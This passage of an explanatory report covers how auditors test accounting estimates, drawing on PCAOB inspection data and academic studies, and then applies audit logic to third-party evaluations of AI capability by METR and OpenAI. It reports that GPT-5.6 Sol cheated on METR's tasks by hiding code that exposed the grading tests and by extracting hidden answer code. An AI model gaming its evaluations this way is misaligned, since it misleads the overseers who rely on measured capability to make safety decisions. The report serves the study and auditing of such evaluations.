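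Management can also refuse, or "waive", an adjustment the auditor proposes. *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, examined such decisions in a large sample of audits inspected by the PCAOB. According to BizTucson's *Preeti Choudhary*, waiving adjustments often led to higher audit costs, longer audits and a greater risk that the company would later have to restate its accounts. A waived amount may therefore be a warning about future accounts even if it is immaterial this year.

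Auditors may also become more lenient on one issue after being strict on another. *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting on Auditors' Acceptance of Aggressive Client Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) describes an experiment in which auditors accepted more aggressive accounting after reporting a serious weakness in the client's controls. If the manufacturer's auditor reports that nobody independent approves the failure rate, the auditor still needs to challenge the rate itself.

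Even an honest management can produce a poor estimate, and focusing too much on bias can make this harder to notice. *Does emphasizing management bias decrease auditors' sensitivity to measurement imprecision?* describes a simplified experiment with participants in an auditor-like role. Too much emphasis on bias made them less alert to imprecision when managers had weaker incentives to slant their figures.

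### Weighing the evidence before signing

Near the end of the audit, the auditor reads the accounts as a whole, looks for unusual relationships between the amounts and reconsiders the original risk assessments. For example, the auditor might have treated the warranty provision as simple but subjective, and then learned that failure rates differ by part version. The estimate is then more complex than the audit plan assumed and may need more testing.

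The auditor also has to resolve conflicts in the evidence. For example, ten favourable reports on the new part cannot outweigh production records showing that most units under warranty don't contain it. AASC's text suggests that the audit file may show how the auditor evaluated the conflicting evidence. A reviewer could then see whether the auditor resolved a contradiction or only recorded it.

The auditor also adds up all known misstatements except clearly trivial ones. The total must include the auditor's best estimate of the errors in the accounts tested, not only the errors found. For instance, if a sample of repair invoices contains mistakes, the auditor uses them to estimate the errors in the invoices outside the sample.

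### Written statements and reports to the audit committee

Under the international standard, the auditor asks management to confirm in writing that its methods, significant assumptions and data are appropriate. These written representations can also cover specific points. For example, the manufacturer's management might confirm that it has considered all the relevant information it knows about, and that it intends and is able to fit the new part to older units.

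When managers sign a specific statement, they take responsibility for it. If they refused to sign, that would be a reason to ask what they are unwilling to confirm. Their signature does not make a weak assumption reasonable, though, because they are the people whose judgment the auditor is testing.

The auditor also reports to those who oversee management, often the audit committee, which is made up of board members who oversee the accounts and the audit. The auditor shares views on significant qualitative aspects of the company's accounting and reports serious control weaknesses in writing. The manufacturer's auditor could tell the committee that all four estimates are reasonable but all raise profit. The committee could then question management about the pattern, even if the auditor has no misstatement to report. In some industries, auditors may also speak directly to regulators, for example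 about a bank's expected credit losses.

Investors do not normally see these discussions, but they can read about any key audit matters in the auditor's published report. The PCAOB's equivalent is critical audit matters, which concern material accounts or disclosures and involve especially challenging, subjective or complex auditor judgment. For the warranty provision, the auditor might explain why the new part made the failure rate difficult to assess and how they tested it. This description is not a separate opinion on the provision.

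### Forms of audit opinion

The form of the auditor's opinion depends on whether the problem is a known misstatement or a lack of evidence, and on how much of the accounts it affects.

| Auditor's conclusion | Opinion | How it could arise at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence and no material misstatement | Unqualified, or "clean" | The four estimates are reasonable and the auditor finds no bias that makes the accounts materially misstated |
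| A material misstatement with a limited effect | Qualified: the accounts are fair except for a stated matter | The lowest reasonable provision is $1.47 million, but management insists on $1.2 million |
| Material misstatements that undermine the accounts as a whole | Adverse: the accounts are not fair | False estimates throughout the accounts turn a large loss into a profit |
| Too little evidence about a matter with a limited possible effect | Qualified | A fire destroys the repair records for one product line, and no other evidence is available |
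| Too little evidence to judge the accounts as a whole | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion | Management denies access to records across the business |

High estimation uncertainty does not by itself require a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. The auditor may have enough evidence to show that the failure rate could reasonably be anywhere from 4.5% to 5.5%, and the company can disclose that uncertainty. A qualified opinion or a disclaimer may be needed if the repair records are missing and the auditor cannot support any range with other evidence, such as the workshop's invoices or customers' complaints.

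Missing records can also change the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. Records may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a fire. But if management refuses access to records that still exist, the auditor has to consider what management might be hiding, as well as whether they can give an opinion.

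## How well auditors evaluate estimates in practice

An auditor can follow every required procedure without changing the accounts, and can change a figure without making it more accurate. The audit raised the manufacturer's warranty provision from $1.2 million to $1.35 million. If claims come to $1.5 million, the correction will have halved the error, from $300,000 to $150,000. If they come to $1.25 million, it will have doubled the error, from $50,000 to $100,000, even though the auditor had good grounds for it. Regulators collect a lot of evidence on whether auditors follow the procedures, but much less is known about whether the procedures change estimates or make them more accurate.

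### What US inspectors find

Each year, PCAOB inspectors review parts of selected audits. If a firm signed an opinion on a company's accounts or its controls over financial reporting without enough appropriate evidence, the PCAOB describes that audit in Part I.A of its report on the firm. The Part I.A deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with such a finding.

In 2025, inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits and inspected 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these rates:

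| Type of audit firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| The six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
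| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Deficiency rates for single firms are based on small samples. PwC's was about 9%, or six of 64 audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. One more deficient audit would have raised it to 11%, so small gaps between firms mean little. The gap between the Big Four and the next two firms is harder to dismiss. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, compared with 13% for KPMG, the highest of the Big Four.

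### Faults in the audits of estimates

These rates cover all kinds of audit work, so they are not failure rates for estimates. The PCAOB groups many of its findings by account, such as revenue or inventory, which spreads the faults in testing estimates across several categories. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), these faults contributed to several of the most common categories. Inspectors most often saw them in three areas:

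- revenue, for example when a company has to estimate a separate price for each item in a bundle
- the values and liabilities that a company records when it buys another business
- forecasts that companies use to calculate fair values or check whether assets have lost value.

The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) on estimates lists five common faults at firms that audit smaller companies. The right-hand column shows how each could occur at the manufacturer.

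| What the auditor failed to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Identify the significant assumptions | The auditor treats the 4% failure rate as a routine input |
| Understand how management tested the sensitivity of critical estimates | The auditor never asks whether management calculated the provision at 4.8% |
| Evaluate whether the method suits the item and follows the accounting framework | The auditor accepts one failure rate for every product line without asking why |
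| Test significant assumptions beyond asking questions or redoing the arithmetic | The auditor talks to the engineers and recalculates the $1.2 million |
| Evaluate whether assumptions are reasonable, beyond tracing them to data | The auditor finds the 4% in the engineers' report and stops there |

In the last example, the auditor has shown only that management copied the number correctly. Before the PCAOB rewrote its standard, Griffith and colleagues heard auditors describe a similar habit of verifying management's numbers. The 2025 list suggests that auditors at some smaller firms still do this under the new standard, although it doesn't show how often.

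The PCAOB also warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimate, letting it sway their own judgment, and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. Inspectors also saw more basic failures. In the PCAOB's examples, one audit team found evidence that contradicted its risk assessment but did not revise the assessment. Another did no work on the significant assumptions behind revenue that a company recorded as its projects progressed. Some auditors' published reports on critical audit matters described procedures the auditors had not performed.

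Some firms now require a second partner to review the completed work on estimates, even when the audit team has not identified a significant risk. Another firm links each likely source of misstatement to a particular part of the estimate. The PCAOB recommends these practices but has not published a comparison of audits with and without them.

### How far the rates describe ordinary audits

At the firms they visit every year, inspectors chose roughly three quarters of the audits they inspected between 2022 and 2024 for their risk. Within each audit, they concentrate on complex areas and on those where they have often found problems. Because this sample is not representative, a rate of 23% does not mean that 23% of all audits lack enough evidence.

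Audits chosen at random are a better guide. In 2024, the PCAOB expected about 19% of them to have a Part I.A finding, compared with 37% of the audits chosen for risk. In 2023, the figures were 39% and 40%. Selecting audits for risk may therefore explain some of the 2024 rate, but it explains very little of the 2023 rate.

Inspectors review only parts of each audit, so they may miss faults elsewhere even when the audits are chosen at random. In 2024, 76% of the randomly chosen audits had at least one deficiency of any kind, including less serious problems and possible breaches of independence rules.

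Inspectors sometimes check areas that they have not often reviewed before, which can be simpler and more routine. They found deficiencies in 10% of these areas in 2024, 15% in 2023 and 14% in 2022, so problems in audit work also occur outside the hardest estimates.

### Disagreement over the 2025 improvement

The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The rate then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

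The firms may have become better at auditing. PCAOB staff credited the 2024 improvement to changes such as more work in person, more training for junior staff and closer supervision. However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) argues that the latest drop is suspiciously large, though a more modest improvement would have been plausible. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 17%, or 14% if 2022 is left out of the trend.

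The inspections had also changed. Accounting Today noted that the PCAOB had a mostly new board and inspection programme by the time it published the 2025 results for the largest firms. The rate could have fallen without any improvement in the auditors' work if inspectors had become more lenient or had chosen easier audits, and the published rates don't show whether they did. In October 2026, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said it was still trying to identify why the rate had fallen.

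Results from other regulators are mixed. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 23% of the 120 audit files it inspected in 2025, compared with 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), which surveys regulators in many countries, found a one percent increase from 2024 to 2025 in inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Such audits had become less common after IFIAR began tracking them in 2014, but have become more common since 2022.

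Regulators differ in how they select audits and define findings, so their rates of findings are not directly comparable. But the international trend gives some reason to doubt that auditing has improved everywhere. The PCAOB's rate for non-US firms in global networks also rose slightly in 2025.

### Whether the revised standards have helped

The Big Four's deficiency rate rose in the first two years after AS 2501 took effect and later fell, but these changes do not show whether the standard made audits better or worse. The rates cover much more than estimates, and the PCAOB describes the rise as a trend coming out of the pandemic. Tougher requirements can also give inspectors more grounds for criticism.

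The IAASB's review of ISA 540 (Revised) is more directly about estimates. The IAASB wants to know whether the standard has made auditors more sceptical, improved their risk assessments and led them to pay more attention to disclosures. Those it consults include audit firms, regulators, investors, companies and academics.

In its questions about retrospective reviews, respondents who report difficulties can say whether economic changes make old estimates hard to compare with new ones, and whether the reviews take more effort than they are worth. For the manufacturer, three years of shortfalls gave the auditor reason to doubt the failure rate. Those shortfalls could be much weaker evidence if the company had replaced its whole product range in the meantime.

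The survey also covers whether problems come from unclear or insufficient wording in the standard. If auditors understand a requirement but ignore it, rewriting it may not help. After the review, the IAASB could change the standard, issue guidance, gather more information or take no action. But the survey collects opinions and experiences, so even very favourable answers would not establish that audited estimates have become more accurate.

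In the United States, the PCAOB still lists the 2018 adoption of AS 2501 as its most recent action on the standard. Hagy (2026) reports in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* that the PCAOB updated its agenda in October 2026, after its first public consultation on the agenda. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists recent work on audit firms' quality control, inspections of broker-dealers' auditors and the letters that auditors provide for securities offerings, but none of these projects revises AS 2501.

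### Whether audits change the reported figures

A Part I.A finding does not necessarily mean the accounts are wrong. Inspectors usually lack the information to decide that, so the audit firm has to do the missing work. Sometimes this work confirms the original opinion. In other cases, according to the PCAOB, auditors have found material misstatements they had missed, and companies have had to correct their published accounts.

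The auditors whom Nelson and colleagues surveyed often changed figures before publication when they suspected earnings management, but Cannon and Bedard found few adjustments to highly uncertain fair values. Good evidence shows that audits sometimes change reported figures, but it does not establish how often they change estimates.

Counting adjustments may also understate the effect of audits. The manufacturer's finance director may choose a more realistic failure rate from the start if they expect the auditor to ask for repair records. The audit would then have improved the provision without producing an adjustment. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know what management would have recorded without an audit.

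### Whether audited values are accurate

Most companies publish only totals, which makes it hard for outsiders to check individual estimates. American property and casualty insurers, however, have to disclose the value of each investment they hold. Many of them own the same bonds, so researchers can compare the values different insurers give the same bond on the same date.

Hogan, Stein and Stuber (2020), in *Auditing the Fair Values of Investment Securities*, used this approach on about 1.32 million security values from 2012 to 2018. For each security, they treated the most common value among the insurers as the consensus and measured each insurer's distance from it. For example, if three insurers value the same bond at $98, a fourth at $101 and a fifth at $104, the consensus is $98 and the errors of the last two are $3 and $6.

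On average, recorded values were too high by only 0.5% of the securities' face value, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. But 34.6% of the values differed from the consensus by more than 5%, which the researchers considered enough to warrant further attention from an auditor. The average error was 16.2% among values above the consensus and 16.8% among those below it.

An insurer's total can be close to the consensus even when many of its individual values are far off, because the differences cancel out. Hogan and colleagues suggest that auditors accept or can justify large differences on individual securities if the whole portfolio looks reasonable. The PCAOB had criticised this approach in its 2011 inspection of KPMG. The firm had set a threshold for pricing differences across a portfolio, and so missed significant differences in individual securities.

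The consensus value may be wrong. If several insurers use the same faulty pricing service, the most common figure will be wrong, and an insurer with a better estimate will appear to have made an error. The researchers acknowledge that the consensus may not be the best value for every security. Their results measure agreement among insurers more directly than accuracy.

They also looked for warning signs that an auditor could have noticed. Some concerned a single security:

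- **The insurer estimated the value itself.** Where values were above the consensus, this was associated with an increase in the error equal to 80% of the average error.
- **The insurer classified the inputs differently from most holders.** The corresponding increase was 69%. Putting a security in a riskier category than usual was also associated with an 11.5% increase in the likelihood of a value more than 5% too high.

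Other signs concerned the insurer as a whole. Heavy overvaluation of its portfolio in the previous year was associated with a 3.3% increase in the likelihood of a large overvaluation this year, and signs of bias in another major estimate with a 4.8% increase.

The researchers counted two groups of auditors as experts: the Big Four, and firms with the most insurance clients in their local market. Clients of both groups had smaller errors than other auditors' clients when there were warning signs about individual securities. The researchers found no such benefit when the signs concerned the insurer as a whole. Auditors could recognise those signs only by connecting information from different years or accounts.

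In one result, though, insurers audited by the local experts had larger errors in their investments when their claims reserves showed signs of bias. The researchers suggest that these auditors may have noticed the problem with the reserve and spent time on it that would otherwise have gone to the investments. An auditor with a fixed budget could face the same choice at the manufacturer after finding a problem with the warranty provision.

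The comparison supports a limited link between auditor expertise and more accurate values. It doesn't prove that expertise caused the smaller errors, because insurers with better valuation departments may also be more likely to hire expert auditors. It also doesn't show how accurate the values would have been without an audit, because it only compares auditors with each other. The evidence that audits make estimates more accurate is therefore much weaker than the evidence that audits sometimes change them.

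### How uncertainty affects lawsuits against auditors

Auditors also have to consider how jurors would judge them if an estimate turns out badly and investors sue. Jurors might blame auditors less when the estimate was very uncertain, because even a careful audit could have missed the problem. But jurors might also think that greater uncertainty called for more work.

Pickerd and Piercey (2021) tested this with a fictional gravel company that used a mathematical model to value its specialised machinery. The machinery ran into problems after the auditors gave a clean opinion. Investors claimed that the auditors should have noticed its poor condition and required a much larger write-down. Fingland, Pickerd and Piercey (2023) summarise the results in *How Does High Uncertainty in Accounting Estimates Impact Auditor Litigation Risk*.

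The researchers recruited 218 college students as mock jurors and 87 attorneys, almost all of whom specialised in business, corporate or securities law. Each participant read a version of the case with high or low estimation uncertainty. The misstated item appeared either on its own line in the income statement or combined with other items. The jurors rated the auditors' negligence from 1 to 10, and the attorneys predicted the jurors' ratings.

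| Uncertainty and presentation | Jurors' average rating | Attorneys' average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, separate line | 6.07 | 4.72 |
| High uncertainty, separate line | 5.57 | 4.95 |
| Low uncertainty, combined line | 5.05 | 4.28 |
| High uncertainty, combined line | 5.46 | 5.65 |

Jurors judged the auditors most harshly when uncertainty was low and the misstated item had its own line, which made the misstatement easy to see. The differences among the other three versions were not statistically significant. High uncertainty therefore made jurors more lenient only when the item had its own line.

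The attorneys expected the opposite, predicting higher negligence ratings when uncertainty was high, although this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). They also planned to concede more on the auditors' behalf in settlement talks and expected a larger final payment.

Most lawsuits against auditors end in a settlement, so the attorneys' mistake could lead auditors of highly uncertain estimates to pay more than they need to, given how jurors would judge them. Fingland and colleagues suggest that auditors should consider this risk when they plan and price their work, and should tell their attorneys about the findings. The experiment used one invented case and proposed negotiations, so it cannot show how much real settlements would change. It also did not test whether the fear of a lawsuit leads auditors to evaluate estimates more carefully.

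## Applying the procedures to judgments about what an AI model can do

Developers base capability judgments mainly on evaluations, which are sets of test tasks that they give to a model and then score. A developer might ask a model to find the mistakes in laboratory instructions, for example, and compare its score with that of trained biologists. From such scores the developer concludes whether the model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability. An outside reviewer can divide that conclusion into the same parts as an accounting estimate:

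| Part | The manufacturer's warranty provision | A capability judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Units × failure rate × repair cost | The choice of evaluations, and the rule for turning scores into a conclusion |
| Data | Sales and repair records | The model's attempts at the tasks ("runs") and their scores |
| Significant assumptions | 4% of units will fail | Testers drew out most of the model's ability; the tasks resemble the steps to real harm; attackers have limited skill and money |
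| Result | $1.2 million | The model does or does not reach the level |

Elicitation is researchers' term for drawing out a model's abilities. Testers can give a model more computing time, better tools or extra training, and its score may rise each time. A low score can therefore mean the model lacks the ability or the testers did too little to bring it out. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from the first interpretation, much as the manufacturer benefits from a low failure rate.

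The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several kinds of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Two resemble an auditor's test of management's process. In a methodology review, assessors ask whether the developer's evaluations measure what they are supposed to. In replication testing, they rerun the evaluations. An open-ended assessment is closer to an independent estimate, because the assessors choose their own methods.

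### Testing the developer's evaluations

A reviewer checking the method asks whether the tasks suit the question. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which might measure the ability to make a biological weapon or only a good grasp of microbiology. The reviewer also checks the difficulty, because a test that every model passes gives no warning of danger, and one that every model fails can miss a risk that an easier test would have detected.

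A reviewer needs to check that the data is accurate and complete. To test accuracy, the reviewer can pick scored runs and read what the model did. Testing completeness requires a list of every run, including those the developer left out of its results. The version tested also has to be the one the developer will release. In November 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version it had just named as final. METR collected most of its reported results after that warning.

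Checking scores in only one direction can bias the result. METR read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of that model and found seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised its estimate of the model's ability by about 28%. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had looked only at failures, which could give it reasons to raise the estimate but none to lower it. An auditor who checked only the manufacturer's unusually expensive repair invoices would have the same problem.

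Elicitation is harder to test because nobody can observe the model's full ability. A reviewer can still check whether more effort keeps raising the score. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried two other scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task), and both seemed to do worse than its usual one. These results are evidence that METR had not missed an easy improvement, although a better scaffold might still exist.

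METR relied on OpenAI's assurances for other assumptions. OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances, said it had not verified them and assumed they were true. The assurances resemble the written representations that management gives an auditor.

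### METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In 2025, OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train the model further. OpenAI therefore had to judge what the model could do both on release and after an attacker had retrained it. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" level for biological and chemical ability and another for cyber ability.

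To estimate the worst case, OpenAI modified the model as an attacker might. It trained versions to comply with unsafe requests, gave one of them extra training on biology and web browsing, and trained another on hacking exercises. It concluded that none of this training brought the model to the High level.

METR (2025) reviewed the method. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts and preliminary results came from a different model, o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the gpt-oss-120b experiments that took the reviewers' comments into account. An auditor in the same position would have examined the warranty formula using another product's repairs, which can reveal a fault in the formula but not a mistake in this year's calculation.

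OpenAI also limited METR's recommendations to those that concerned elicitation or additional evaluations, bore on catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it.

Much of the review concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which models correct faulty laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had scored above the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, missing only the one for ProtocolQA. For a model near that level, the conclusion could depend on this one test, just as most of the uncertainty in the warranty provision comes from the failure rate.

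METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Each of the six has a close equivalent in an audit:

| What METR asked for | The auditor's equivalent | What METR found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More checks on ProtocolQA | Is the data accurate? | An earlier version had overstated performance; OpenAI used a corrected one and reran all the models |
| Training data more like ProtocolQA | Did management consider a less favourable assumption? | OpenAI added laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors |
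| Results at different amounts of computing | How sensitive is the estimate? | OpenAI's paper showed this for one evaluation |
| The attacker's assumed skill, data and computing power | What supports the assumption? | OpenAI defined them |
| Refusals counted separately from failures | Does the data measure the right thing? | OpenAI reported results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Clear criteria for the High level | What does the framework require? | OpenAI did not publish them |

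Separating refusals from failures matters because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question scores zero even if it could have answered correctly. An attacker can train the model to stop refusing, so counting refusals as inability would understate the risk.

The most serious gap was that METR could not see OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI first told METR that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, possible attacks, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", or limits set in advance, for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR could therefore examine how OpenAI produced the scores but not whether they met OpenAI's thresholds. Similarly, an auditor who could not see the accounting rule behind a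 provision would have no basis for saying that the provision complied with it.

OpenAI gave its own account in the document it published with the model. Three outside reviewers, including METR, made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. It explained why it rejected some of the others. For example, one recommendation was to use a stronger scaffold, which makes several attempts and keeps the best, in every evaluation. OpenAI decided against this because it expected limited gains from full reruns. That forecast may be right, but it comes from the party under review, so a reviewer would want to see the partial experiments behind it.

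The same document describes the results of OpenAI's hacking exercises as probably "lower bounds on model capability", since better elicitation could raise them substantially. A lower bound below a threshold cannot show that the model's capability is below it. OpenAI also ran a harder test that required complete attacks on a simulated network. No model solved any scenario, even with hints, and a score of zero on a harder test leaves more room for error than a score just under the threshold.

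METR considered five of its six urgent requests met and the sixth partly addressed. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, although METR's own breakdown adds up to eight. METR conducted the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison of the draft and final papers concerning the missing thresholds. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some evidence about the thresholds, an issue METR had been unable to settle.

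### An independent range for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR also measures a model's ability by its time horizon. It gives the model software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, mostly by timing people it has hired. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours would complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and a larger share of shorter ones.

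In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

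| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The scoring rule is a significant assumption. Leaving out the cheating runs raises the estimate to about six times its value under the standard rule, and counting them as successes raises it to at least 23 times that value. Each confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR has chosen a rule, so an outsider who read only "5 to 40 hours" would miss most of the uncertainty.

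An assumption can also become significant from one year to the next. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs. Counting those runs as successes instead of failures raised the time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, but the difference did not affect METR's conclusions. A reviewer who approved the rule of counting cheating as failure then, and did not re-examine it, would have missed how much it mattered seven months later.

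Each scoring rule can be defended. If the aim is to measure whether a model can do the work within the rules, a cheating run is a failure. But scoring it as a failure also assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut, while scoring it as a success assumes that it could have. Omitting the run avoids both assumptions but discards evidence, and in this case it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a high estimate. The right choice depends on what the threshold is meant to capture, so a reviewer needs to know the developer's criteria first.

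### Why an auditor could not use these figures as a range

Under the PCAOB's rule against unsupported amounts, a reviewer could not treat 11.3 and 270 hours as the two ends of a range, because METR does not consider any of its three results a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the lengths that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and the middle one has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The lowest depends on a scoring rule that the evidence cannot confirm, so rejecting the other two is not enough to support it.

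An auditor would conclude that this test alone does not provide sufficient appropriate evidence for any range. This is different from finding the estimate very uncertain, since the warranty range was also wide but the auditor could support both ends of it. Better testing could reduce much of the width for GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from test tasks that allowed cheating and from a shortage of long tasks. METR could, for example, close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. It could also vary the instructions and the exact wording of tasks, which it believes influence how often models cheat.

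An auditor in this position looks for other evidence, and METR did the same. It considered other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI ability, and inferred that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research work. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement.

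That conclusion may well be correct, but it depends on evidence other than the time horizon. Some of the scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, so an auditor would test them like any other company data. The argument also works only if the best existing models are clearly below the Critical level.

A retrospective review of the trend would compare an earlier projection with what happened. In November 2025, METR projected that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. Even two months after that date, GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours under the standard scoring rule fits the projection, but its 71 hours under a different rule does not. Because the outcome is itself an estimate that depends on the scoring rule, the review cannot settle whether the projection was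 good. It would be circular to prefer 11.3 hours because it fits the trend and then cite it as proof that the trend has held.

METR also warned readers against treating its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance that would tell readers how far a reviewer had to rely on the developer. At the lowest level, which it describes as the peak of current practice, reviewers depend heavily on information from the company. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. It also argues that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only checking those the company has chosen.

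### Why a threshold changes the rule

Suppose a developer promises stricter protections for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, an invented threshold that neither METR nor OpenAI uses. The developer now has to decide whether a model reaches that threshold, while the manufacturer's management only has to choose an amount.

The manufacturer's warranty provision of $1.35 million is acceptable in its accounts because it lies within the auditor's range, which runs up to $1.815 million. Suppose a bank will lend to the company only if management can state that the expected warranty cost is below $1.5 million. The evidence does not support that statement, because amounts above $1.5 million are also reasonable.

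A claim about a capability threshold is like the statement to the bank. The reviewer should accept that a model is below the threshold only if the whole of a well-supported range lies below it. If the whole range is at or above the threshold, the developer has to treat the model as having reached it. If the range straddles the threshold, the reviewer should report that the developer has not supported its claim, without asserting that the model is dangerous. The developer can then collect better evidence or act as though the model has reached the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out the dangerous ability.

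METR's results show how the rule works with a threshold of 40 hours:

| Model and treatment of cheating | 95% interval | Does it support "below 40 hours"? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cheating counts as failure | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cheating counts as success and the seven faulty tasks are left out | 2 to 17.4 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours | No, because it reaches the threshold |
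| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |

For the older model, the choice of scoring rule does not matter, because even the less favourable rule gives an estimate well below the threshold. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard estimate of 11.3 hours is less than a third of the threshold, but the estimate is not robust and the interval around it extends at least as far as the threshold. A developer could not use that estimate to support a claim of a comfortable margin.

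The rule also reverses the effect of uncertainty. In accounts, a wider range makes management's figure easier to accept. When a developer claims that a model's capability is below a threshold, a wider range makes the claim harder to support, because the most dangerous end of the range is the one that matters. A reviewer who wants to avoid an argument with the developer may be tempted to make the range too narrow, so the evidence for leaving out high values deserves the closest examination.

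Developers could object that no model would ever pass, since a reviewer can always imagine an untested technique that would reveal greater ability. The auditor's rule on ranges partly addresses this objection, because it also excludes high values that no evidence supports. But under the rule, developers bear the consequences of poor measurement, since a harmless model with weak tests could face the same restrictions as a dangerous one. The rule also doesn't specify how much confidence to require. METR reports 95% intervals by convention, and a reviewer might want more confidence than that where a mistake could kill many people.

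METR used similar reasoning in its November 2025 report. It took 20 hours as a cautious upper limit for the following six months and judged that this was below the ability needed for the catastrophes it was considering. It did not put a number on that ability, so readers cannot check how large the margin was.

### What a laboratory trial adds

The assumption that test tasks resemble real harm is difficult to check with more tests of the same kind, so a reviewer can look for evidence from people using the models. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

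The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

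The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI making no difference, cutting the success rate by about three quarters, or more than doubling it.

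To apply the threshold rule, suppose a developer's threshold is at least a doubling of a beginner's chance of success. The interval includes 2, so the trial does not show that these models were below the threshold. If the threshold were a tripling, the whole interval would lie below it, and the trial would support the claim that these models were below the threshold in this setting. A developer that cited the trial as proof of no effect would be treating a lack of evidence as evidence in its favour.

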